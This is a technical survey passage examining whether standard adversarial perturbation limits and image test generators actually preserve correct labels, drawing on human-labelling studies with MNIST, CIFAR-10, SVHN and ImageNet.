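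Tramèr and colleagues prove that solving the problem by building a perfectly aligned distance would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance for digits, one can store ten labelled images, one of each digit, and give any new digit the label of the nearest stored image. If the new image is a 5, only the stored 5 has the same label, so by the definition of alignment it must be the nearest. This "nearest-neighbour" classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not, and that distance is aligned.

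A tester with an aligned distance would therefore not need the seeds' labels or the model under test. But alignment requires every 5, however badly written, to be closer to every other 5 than to any 6. Reusing a seed's label requires only that all images within ε of the seed share that label, and for a clear digit even L2 meets this condition if ε is tiny. The lemma rules out a simpler distance that reliably separates all label-preserving changes from all others, so any limit on such a distance is a compromise between allowing the changes that preserve the label and excluding those that don't.

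### Digits altered within the limit, judged by people

How bad the compromise is for digits is an empirical matter, and Tramèr and colleagues measured it. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained models to withstand fairly large changes. They set out to find, for 100 random test digits, a small change that would make people give a different label. The search did not involve any model under test. For L0 it worked as follows:

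1. Take the training images that show a different digit from the seed, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Make many variants of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, shearing it up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%.
3. Pick the variant closest to the seed.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into regions.
5. Copy every combination of these regions into the seed, and use a generative model to estimate which result is the most plausible example of the new digit.

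In one case, the seed was an 8 and the nearest variant was a 3. They differed in three regions, but changing one of them was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Leaving out unnecessary regions halved the size of the changes on average. Step 2 assumes that variants keep their label, so a rotated 3 must still be a 3. Tramèr and colleagues used human judgements to check this and discard variants whose label had changed.

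The L∞ search was simpler. It picked a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a seed showing a 1, and moved every pixel towards the target as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. They labelled the unaltered digits reliably, with all of them agreeing on 98 of the 100 and more than 90% agreeing on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

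| Kind of change | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ limit 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ limit 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 changes altered 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image. Of the 100 L0 images, 55 were changed successfully. People kept the original label for 34 and did not reach 70% agreement on the rest. (The paper reports 18 undecided images, but the other two counts leave only 11.) A tester could not use the undecided images either, because they have no clear correct answer.

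Each success shows that ε*(x) for that seed is no larger than the limit, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is larger, because a better search might have succeeded. At a limit of 0.4, the automated search changed 37% of the labels and a person with an image editor changed 88%, although both started from random test digits. The true share of digits whose label can change within a limit is therefore at least the higher of the two results.

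These results come from a deliberate search for the worst case, so they do not imply that random noise of up to 0.4 would turn 88% of digits into other digits. But every image within ε of the original is supposed to keep its label, and at 0.4 this failed for at least 44 of the 50 digits altered by hand. A tester can repeat the exercise for another task in an afternoon with a few dozen starting inputs, an editing tool that enforces the proposed limit, and some colleagues who have not seen the originals. If the colleagues often give the altered inputs new labels, the limit is too large to assume that the original labels still hold.

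### Models that pass because they keep the old label

If a limit allows the correct label to change, a test that reuses the old label gives higher scores to models that wrongly keep their old answer. Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to keep its answer under any L∞ change up to 0.3. Against changes within that limit chosen to cause errors, and scored by the old labels, the ordinary network got 0% right and the specially trained one 92%. On the digits that people had relabelled at 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time and the specially trained one never did. The 33% is imprecise because people relabelled relatively few digits at 0.3, but the ordinary network also did better at 0.4 and on the L0 changes. All the models built to withstand changes did worse than the ordinary network on the relabelled digits.

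The developers of one of the models had proved mathematically that for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could move its answer away from the test label. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automated examples at 0.4, including those on which people had kept the label. It gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand.

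We would expect these figures from a model that almost never changes its answer. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so such a model would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. The proof correctly shows that the model's answer will match the seed's label. But if someone turns a certified digit into a different one within the limit, that same proof guarantees that the model will be wrong and that a test against the seed's label will miss the error.

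A network can learn to ignore changes that people notice and still read ordinary digits well. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in the dataset without defining it. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and remains so under L∞ noise of 0.4. People don't identify an 8 by counting bright pixels, but a model that relied on such clues could do well both on the original test set and on altered copies of it with the same labels.

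### The argument from class separation

There is a serious case for the usual limits. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distances between differently labelled images in four standard datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. They call a dataset *r-separated* if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart.

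| Dataset | Usual ε | Twice ε | Closest pair with different labels, both from the training set | Closest pair with different labels, one from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every row, even the closest pair is more than 2ε apart, with a few exceptions. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, two of which were copies of the same picture with different labels, and the ImageNet subset had a handful of similar cases.

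The factor of two matters because it keeps the regions around images of different classes from overlapping. Suppose a classifier labels every input with the nearest class, measuring distance to the closest member of each class. A dataset image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change of less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be fully accurate on such data and also withstand every change up to r, so the data do not force a choice between the two.

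The correct label can change within r even when the dataset is separated, as the digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues show. The closest differently labelled pair in MNIST is 0.737 apart, more than twice 0.3, so the dataset is separated for a limit of 0.3. People still gave new labels to 21% of the digits altered automatically within that limit, and to 26% of those altered by hand. For a limit of 0.4, the closest training pair is slightly too near, but every test digit is at least 0.812 from any training image with a different label, which is more than twice the limit. Even so, 88% of the handmade examples changed their label at 0.4.

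The inference fails because a dataset contains only some of the images that people can read. The digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. A 5 with a faint grey stroke closing its lower half is easy to recognise as a 6, but MNIST contains no such digit. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset collected in the same way might contain none of their altered digits. The distance from a seed to the nearest 6 in the dataset is therefore a poor guide to ε*(x), which depends on the distance to the nearest picture that people would *call* a 6.

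L∞ also makes black-and-white images look well separated whatever they show. The distance between two images is 1 if a single pixel is white in one and black in the other, so shifting a 5 one pixel to the side puts it that far from the original. A large L∞ distance between a 5 and a 6 is therefore weak evidence that they differ in a way people care about. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that the classes in a dataset can be separated even when an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong class, because separation only requires that no image of another class lies within a certain radius.

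Yang and colleagues, who studied whether accuracy and robustness conflict, write that their measurements do not cover the whole distribution from which the images come, and that there may well be dogs that look like cats, though rarely in a clean dataset. Their MNIST limit was 0.1, a third of the smallest L∞ limit in the human study. At 0.1, a stroke can fade only from 1 to 0.9 and the background can rise only from 0 to 0.1, so it is hard to see how a clearly written digit could become another one. The best reason to trust this limit is that people can still read the digit at that contrast, and the distances between dataset images add little further support.

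In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove a result about any rule for sorting all possible images of n by n pixels into classes, including the rule "ask this person". If a class contains no more than half of those images, changing roughly n pixels is enough to move most of its members out of the class. For grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, their formula implies that 44 pixel changes are enough for all but about 2% of such a class. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, changing about 584 of the 150,528 colour values (less than 0.4%) is enough.

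Human labels meet the condition as long as at least half of all possible images have no label, which is a safe assumption because nearly all of them look like static. The theorem is of limited concern to testers, though, because an image can also leave its class by becoming unreadable, and because "most members" refers to every possible picture that a person would call a 5, including enormous numbers of very noisy ones. The clean 5s in a dataset are such a tiny part of that class that all of them could belong to the exceptional 2%. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for *every* image that people can read, but it does not give ε*(x) for any particular seed.

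### Limits in working tools

Since nobody can calculate ε*(x), tools use rules of thumb. Xie, Chen and colleagues state in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* that DeepHunter assumes its changes preserve the label. The tool allows only one geometric change because, in their experience, repeated ones tend to produce invalid images. It can change pixel values repeatedly, so those changes need a numerical cap.

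That cap combines L0 and L∞. Huawei (2019) published a fuzzing tool based on DeepHunter whose documentation describes the rule, with constants of 0.02 and 0.2:

- If fewer than 2% of the pixels have changed, they may change by any amount.
- Otherwise, every change must be smaller than 20% of the brightness range, or 51 steps on the 0–255 scale.

The combination makes sense because a few specks of dirt can be completely black without hiding the picture, and a slight dimming can safely affect every pixel. On an MNIST digit, the rule allows either 15 pixels to change freely or all 784 to change by just under 0.2. People relabelled digits after changes to 25.9 pixels on average, or at an L∞ limit of 0.3, so both allowances are below those levels, although some digits may change label with smaller changes. A percentage is riskier for large photographs, because 2% of a 224-by-224 picture is about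 1,000 pixels, enough to cover a 31-by-31 square. If the label depends on a small object, such as a distant traffic light, a generator could remove it without breaking the rule.

The cap also depends on which image the tool compares with the new one. Unlike DeepHunter, Huawei's code compares each new image only with the one it was directly made from, so the full limit applies again at every step. After k steps that each stay within ε, the total distance from the original can be as much as k × ε. Two steps can completely change 30 pixels, more than it took on average to give a digit a new label. Under the other setting, two steps can change every pixel by close to 0.4, the limit at which 88% of the handmade digits changed label, and three steps can exceed 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. By default the tool runs for up to 10,000 rounds. Random noise partly cancels out from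 one step to the next, but repeated blurring or darkening does not. The tool copies the seed's label to every later image and returns it at the end as the "ground truth".

The code also has a more basic fault: it reverses the comparison in its documentation. When more than 2% of the pixels have changed, it accepts any change smaller than 256, which on a 0–255 scale means every change. It applies the stricter limit of 51 only when few pixels have changed. If the images are stored on a scale from 0 to 1, no difference can reach 51, so the check accepts everything. These faults are easy to overlook because the tool still runs and reports plenty of failures. Before relying on a cap, a tester should try it on a pair of images it ought to reject, such as a digit and a blank grey square.

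A tool can easily control accumulated change by keeping the original seed and measuring every later image against it. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) reports that TensorFuzz does this by keeping the total noise on an image within one L∞ limit. The images stay recognisable but are less varied. Rotations and shifts need separate totals, in degrees and in pixels of movement, because even a harmless shift exceeds any useful L∞ limit. Ten rotations of 18 degrees turn a 6 into a 9, although each one alone would leave it a 6.

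## Standard limits on photographs, judged by people

A widely used limit for photographs is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which lets each red, green or blue value change by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. This limit, rounded to 0.031, looked very safe for CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' measurements of class separation.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses this limit to rank classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs that each show one of ten things, such as a frog or a truck. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four search methods, on the 10,000 test images. A model's robust accuracy is the share of these images that it labels correctly and for which no search finds a change within the limit that alters its label. An ordinary network on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Most of the high scores come from adversarial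 training, in which developers keep altering the training images to fool the model and teach it to give the original label anyway. Both the training and the score therefore assume that the original label still holds after the change.

### The images that fooled a strong model

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record. They also fitted curves to predict how robust accuracy grows with model size and the amount and quality of training data. The curves flatten near 90%, however much computing power one adds. They wanted to know whether the missing 10% came from a flaw in their curves or from the test.

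Their model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 images. Three members of the research team assigned the altered version of each to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 did the same, with similar instructions. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered images. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the altered images.

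Because some correct answers were lucky guesses, Bartoldson and colleagues accepted an image as still matching its original label only if at least two of the four raters gave that label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They accepted 1,902 images and rejected 727, just under 28% of the model's recorded failures.

The 727 rejected images are called "invalid" here, a broader use of the word than Riccio and Tonella's. It includes a horse altered until it is clearly a dog, although anyone can label that image. In 39% of the rejected images, or about 284, the model and most of the people agreed on a class other than the original label, so these are false alarms. The other 443 or so were too unclear to have a correct answer.

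The rule favours the original label. If two people confidently see a dog and the third confidently sees the original horse, the image stays in the test. A majority vote would have rejected at least as many images, and probably more.

But the alterations did not cause every rejection. The model classified 93.68% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so it had already misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 before any search began. A test generator that follows the usual loop would have dropped those seeds at the start. The human raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. Since the rule depends only on the altered version, some of the 727 may have been unreadable before they were altered.

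### What the corrected score leaves out

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the rejected images from the test and calculated the score again:

7,371 ÷ (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 ÷ 9,273 = 79.49%.

They also estimated a score for people by adding the raters' average number of correct answers to 7,371, the number of images the model got right. This gives 90.46% on the full test and 96.46% without the 727 images. The first figure is close to the level at which the curves flatten, which suggests that part of the gap to 100% is due to the test and that better models cannot close that part.

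Both human scores assume that people would have given the original label to the other 7,371 images, which nobody checked. The model had learned to keep its answer under changes of up to 8/255, so its passes could include images whose correct label had changed. A correction that examines only the failures would miss these images and can never lower the score. Suppose 5% of the passes, or 369 images, had become unreadable. Removing them too would give 7,002 ÷ 8,904 = 78.6%. If they clearly showed another class instead, they would stay in the test as errors, giving 7,002 ÷ 9,273 = 75.5%.

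The panel also had only three people, all members of the research team who knew that they were looking at altered images. The fourth rater was a neural network, and its vote could keep an image in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people are few, and they put some of the images online as a quiz. The study is good evidence that the standard limit fails for a sizeable share of the images that fool a strong model, but the exact figure of 727 is much less reliable.

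The same problem can affect training. In one example, the weaker search that Bartoldson and colleagues used during training changed an image of a horse into one that could show either a horse or a dog. The training procedure still labels such an image "horse", which teaches the model to ignore a change that people can see.

### Alterations designed with ordinary networks

Earlier experiments had found much weaker effects on people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten ordinary networks at once, for example to make them classify a cat as a dog. Their L∞ limit was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, then saw flashes of random noise, and chose between two classes.

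People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the unaltered ones. To check whether the alteration had simply made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. People made fewer mistakes with the upside-down pattern, although the difference was only borderline significant for spiders and snakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make networks classify it as a dog. They chose the class that the alteration aimed at more often than chance.

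Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people rather than changed the class, because people with no time limit generally still saw the original animal. The label that matters to a tester is the one people give after a proper look, so mistakes after a glimpse of 63 to 71 milliseconds do not show that a limit on alterations is too large.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. People made mistakes on 13.5% of cat and dog pictures altered by up to 32/255, compared with 8.9% with the flipped pattern. They then used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and a more sensitive question. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Even at 2/255, people chose the version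 altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. In the experiment with two rival targets, they did so 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

A 52% preference is interesting for the study of vision but has little bearing on whether the original label still holds, since nobody mistook the omelette for a cat. When people had to name what was in a single picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 limit.

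The pictures could explain part of the difference from Bartoldson and colleagues' result. Veerabadran and colleagues used photographs at least 256 pixels wide, which contain far more detail than CIFAR-10's, so a small change may do less harm. The two studies also used different kinds of network to design the changes. Separating these explanations requires keeping the photographs the same and varying only the network.

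### The same photographs with different networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, trained one ordinary and three robust versions of the same network design, ResNet-50. The robust versions differed in how large the alterations could be during adversarial training, with maximum L2 distances of 1, 3 or 10. With each network, the researchers searched for changes to the same photographs that would move the network's answer away from the right category.

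The participants were 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab, with no time limit on the answer. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

When changes of L2 size 30 were designed on the network trained against changes of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size designed on the ordinary network barely affected people. Gaziv and colleagues also tried to steer people towards a category chosen in advance, and succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had practically no effect. Designing changes on the network was evidently far better than blending at finding the few changes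 that matter to people.

An L2 distance of 30 is hard to picture. These photographs measure 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. If the change is spread evenly, each value moves by

30 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20/255.

That is two and a half times the CIFAR-10 limit, five times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and ten times the size of the changes used to train the most effective of the robust networks. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that the standard ImageNet limit is unsafe. But people already chose the target category about 10% of the time at an L2 distance of 9, or about 6/255, which hints at a possible problem closer to that limit.

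Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 because they estimated that people can still recognise the object under *random* noise of that size. A tester might reasonably set a limit the same way, by adding noise to a few seeds and checking that colleagues can still read them. The experiment shows that this method can fail badly when a search chooses the change. The rule in Huawei's fuzzing tool allows every colour value to move by up to 50 steps, two and a half times the average change in the experiment. That limit may be adequate for random edits to a photograph, but it offers very little protection if a robust network guides the search.

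### Why better models weaken the assumption

A search for failures finds the alterations that most easily change the model's answer. An ordinary network relies partly on faint pixel patterns that people do not notice, and altering those patterns is enough to change its answer. A photograph of a horse altered this way still shows a horse, so the recorded failure is a real error.

Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore many of those patterns, so the search has to alter the features the network still uses. The more closely these match the features people use, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of a coat, the more the search has to change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues noticed changes to edges, textures and colours in the parts of their altered images that matter for recognising the object.

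If a model agreed with people about every possible image, its answer could differ from the seed's label only when people's answer did too, so none of its recorded failures on readable images would be real errors. No existing model is close to this, but the argument explains why a limit that worked for one model can fail for a better one, even with the same test generator. The argument is also consistent with the digits on which Tramèr and colleagues' robust models wrongly kept the old label. A robust model can miss some changes that people notice and be sensitive to others, so the false alarms among its failures don't indicate how many missed failures there are among its passes.

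Later work supports the mechanism. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), small changes designed with robust networks altered an image's content in ways people could interpret, while even the most robust standard model produced no visible change. *L-WISE* (2024) used robust networks to help people learn categories by making each image a clearer example of its class. In one picture, the change added what looked like a whole second antelope.

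"Better" here has to mean more human-like, not just more accurate. *Adversarial Alignment* (2023) found that fooling more accurate ImageNet networks took larger, more visible changes, but that these changes had less to do with the features people use to recognise objects. Training networks to rely on the same features as people reversed the second trend. A tester who switches to a more accurate model therefore can't assume that false alarms will rise, but should expect them to if the new model has had adversarial training.

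The human results also call for caution, because people who must choose from a short list may pick an answer based on a colour or texture without recognising the object. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers re-examined claims that people and networks agree about adversarial images. The agreement depended heavily on which images and possible answers people saw, and it fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for such details. Gaziv and colleagues' nine buttons had no "none of these" option, so their 90% includes both pictures that had become another animal and pictures that had become unclear. The original label fails in both cases, but a tester who wants to relabel the images needs to know which case applies to each. The 60% success rate for categories chosen in advance is harder to explain by guessing.

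### Where the benchmark stands

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) adds a small piece of evidence at the standard limit. Fort had helped develop a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. A team that included Tramèr reported breaking it almost completely, but their program started each round of changes from the previous round's output, the same fault as in Huawei's tool. Over 20 rounds, changes meant to stay within 8/255 could reach 160/255. Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake.

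When Fort kept the changes within 8/255, some still fooled a stronger version of the classifier. Fort showed two of these pictures to a lecture audience and gave them a short list of possible answers. Most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the classifier had. We can't judge how often this happens from two hand-picked pictures and a short list of answers. Fort still reasonably concludes that a benchmark should count a new answer as an error only after people have checked that the change hasn't altered what they see.

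RobustBench has not adopted such a check. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' model was still first in its CIFAR-10 ranking at 73.71%, scored against the original labels of all 10,000 images. Another model, MeanSparse, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers this to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in the ranking, none published after 2024. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of the unaltered images right.

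Outside the ranking, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 76.63% at the same limit, for a network that had no adversarial training. The network starts from random internal states, so they tested it with a version of AutoAttack made for randomised models, and they warn against comparing the result directly with the leaderboard.

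Bartoldson and colleagues' remedy of leaving out the rejected images is difficult to turn into a shared benchmark. The search tailors changes to one model, so an image that becomes unreadable when the target is their model may stay clear when the target is a weaker one. Each new model would need its own round of human labelling. Without that, small differences near the top of the ranking are hard to interpret. Bartoldson and colleagues' two models in the ranking are 2.12 points apart, or 212 images, while the raters rejected 727 of the images on which the better one failed.

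## How often image test generators keep the label

The searches behind RobustBench keep every colour value within 8/255 of the original. Most test generators have no limit that tight, and one that works in latent space may change the whole picture. Researchers have to show such images to people to find out how often they keep the seed's label. Riccio and Tonella did this for five generators.

### Five generators and 220 raters

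Two of the five tools, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, edit pixels. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, the tool by Dunn and colleagues, change the image inside a generative model, and DeepJanus moves the control points of a drawing. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to test one network instead of comparing several, so it relied on the seed's label like the others. They ran each tool until it had recorded 100 failures on MNIST, 100 on SVHN (the photographs of house numbers) and 20 on ImageNet. They left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because it lacked a workable description of photographs. The seeds were all 5s for the digit datasets and all pizzas for ImageNet.

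The raters were 220 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and two of them looked at each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or "not a digit". For ImageNet, they chose from four options, which were "pizza", whatever the network had answered, another real object, and no real object. Each survey also contained one image with an obvious answer, to catch people who clicked at random.

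Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two raters disagreed. They then calculated what share of the remaining images was valid, and what share of the valid images still had the seed's label. The table's counts of kept labels are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Generator | Raters agreed | Valid | Valid and kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 of 100 | 75 (81%) | 69 (92%) |
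| | DLFuzz | 99 of 100 | 99 (100%) | 98 (99%) |
| | SINVAD | 96 of 100 | 96 (100%) | 56 (58%) |
| | Feature Perturbations | 94 of 100 | 93 (99%) | 50 (54%) |
| | DeepJanus | 96 of 100 | 96 (100%) | 89 (93%) |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 of 100 | 52 (77%) | 41 (79%) |
| | DLFuzz | 73 of 100 | 70 (96%) | 35 (50%) |
| | SINVAD | 74 of 100 | 67 (90%) | 6 (9%) |
| | Feature Perturbations | 75 of 100 | 61 (81%) | 28 (46%) |
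| | DeepJanus | 76 of 100 | 46 (61%) | 4 (9%) |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 of 20 | 18 (90%) | 17 (94%) |
| | DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 20 (100%) | 19 (95%) |
| | SINVAD | 10 of 20 | 6 (60%) | 5 (83%) |
| | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |

SINVAD's results on SVHN show why checking that an image is valid is a poor substitute for checking that its label still holds. People recognised a house number in 90% of its images, one of the best results for that dataset, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, a 5. In one published example, the 5 had become a convincing 1.

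Across all five tools, only about 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label. A tester who trusted the original labels would have reported 500 errors on the SVHN house numbers. The raters confirmed 114 of them as 5s that the network had misread. Another 182 showed a different digit, 70 showed no digit, and the raters disagreed about the other 134. The network may also have misread the new digit in some of the 182, but the test report would still give the wrong expected answer. The raters confirmed 362 of the 500 failures on MNIST and 61 of the 80 on ImageNet.

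### How far to trust the percentages

SINVAD's 58% on MNIST is 56 images out of 96. If those images are a random sample of what SINVAD makes from 5s, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true rate is 48% to 68%. Feature Perturbations, at 54%, is well inside that range, so the study gives no reason to prefer either tool on MNIST.

The ImageNet samples are much smaller. When all n images keep their label, the lower end of Wilson's interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84). For the 20 pizza images from Feature Perturbations, that is 84%, so the true rate of lost labels could be as high as about one in six, even though all 20 kept theirs. SINVAD's 83% is five images out of six, with an interval of 44% to 97%. The large gaps on SVHN are much less likely to be due to chance. SINVAD's 9% there has an interval of 4% to 18%, far below DeepXplore's 79%.

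These intervals account only for sampling error, not for variation across seed classes or networks, since the study used one of each per dataset. They also exclude the disputed images, about a quarter of the SVHN total. DeepXplore's 79% on SVHN is 41 of 52 images, with another 32 in dispute. If all 32 were clear 5s, the rate would be 87%, and if none were, it would be 49%. An image that two raters disagree on is probably unclear, so excluding such images makes the tools look better than they are.

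It is also unclear how many of the 35 labels lost on SVHN were caused by DLFuzz's changes. The changes were slight, and people accepted 96% of the images as house numbers, but half of the accepted images no longer counted as a 5. SVHN pictures are small and blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit, so people might have disagreed with the label even before the change. The surveys included generated images and attention checks, but no unaltered seeds for comparison.

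### Newer generative models

Maryam and colleagues used nearly the same rating procedure for GIFTbench, which runs the same search in three kinds of generative model. Their 364 raters judged failures from five tasks, again with two raters per image. The table gives the share of valid images that kept the seed's label when the search used the larger of its two basic step sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
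|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 73 (49%) | 42 of 67 (63%) | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| SVHN | 8 of 26 (31%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 5 of 22 (23%) | 37 of 54 (69%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 71 (32%) | 46 of 82 (56%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 20 (75%) | 44 of 86 (51%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

These searches recorded 1,104 failures, and the raters confirmed the original label for 363 of them, about a third. The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and worst on both sets of digits. The paper reports that this model kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a difference of 32 images and a ratio of about seven.

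The two ImageNet rows show that results from a single seed class may not apply to other classes. The diffusion model kept 86% of the pizza labels but only 56% of the teddy bear labels, with the same network under test and the same rating method. With the smaller step, the gap was wider, at 93% against 49%. Riccio and Tonella's good results on ImageNet come only from pizzas, so they may not hold for photographs in general.

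The search method also affects how often the label holds. Feature Perturbations and GIFTbench's GAN version both used BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, to make images of pizzas. Feature Perturbations kept the label in all 20 cases and GIFTbench in about half, a gap too large to be chance. Feature Perturbations follows the gradient, while GIFTbench relies on random changes. The tested networks also differed, so the search method may not explain the whole gap.

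Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that a larger basic step makes images lose their labels more often. With the larger step, the share of kept labels rose in seven of the 15 combinations of task and model and fell in eight. One fall was steep, from 15 of 26 to 4 of 22 for the diffusion model on SVHN. This result does not show that large changes are harmless, because a search with the smaller basic step can still end up far from the seed. GIFTbench doubles its step whenever a round brings no improvement, returns to the basic size once the score improves, and does not limit the total distance from the seed.

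### The 80% figure and HyNeA

The 80% that Dunn and colleagues report for their tool comes from an earlier experiment in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020). BigGAN generated an image of a chosen class, and the experiment continued only if the network under test recognised that class. Five people then voted on each image. They voted on the unaltered version first, and those who accepted it saw the altered version beside it and decided whether it still showed the same thing.

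On average, a majority rejected 53 of 192 unaltered images (28%), although the network had accepted them all. The 80% excludes these rejected seeds. A tester who doesn't have people check the seeds should therefore expect a correct label on about 0.72 × 0.80 = 58% of the tests, assuming that an image that didn't show the class before the change doesn't show it afterwards. The later paper says the same experiments confirmed that the generator consistently produces the intended class, which is hard to reconcile with a 28% rejection rate.

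HyNeA, the diffusion-based tool by Weissl and colleagues, has the best result among the recent tools in a direct comparison:

| Generator | Label preservation | Realism (0 to 1) | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% |

Twenty people gave usable answers, 11 for one batch of images and 9 for the other. Each batch held ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and only two from GIFTbench, a pizza and a teddy bear. GIFTbench's 0.463 is therefore based on four images. More raters would make the estimate for those four more precise but would not show how often the tool's other images keep their label. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is better supported because it is based on 20 images from each tool, covering the same ten classes.

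The raters often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.336, on a scale where 0 means people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. When raters give different answers about the same image, a tester has no reliable label for it, regardless of the average.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

HyNeA's 79%, Feature Perturbations' 80% and DLFuzz's 99% can't be compared directly, because the studies asked people different questions and counted the answers differently.

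| Study | Raters per image | What they answered | What counts as a kept label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues | Up to 5 | Does this still show the class, with the original alongside? | A majority says yes |
| Riccio and Tonella | 2 | Which digit or object is this? | The seed's class, among valid images without a dispute |
| Maryam and colleagues | 2 | Which digit or object is this? | The seed's class, among valid images without a dispute |
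| Weissl and colleagues | 9 or 11 | Is this class present: yes, no or unsure? | The average share of raters who say yes |

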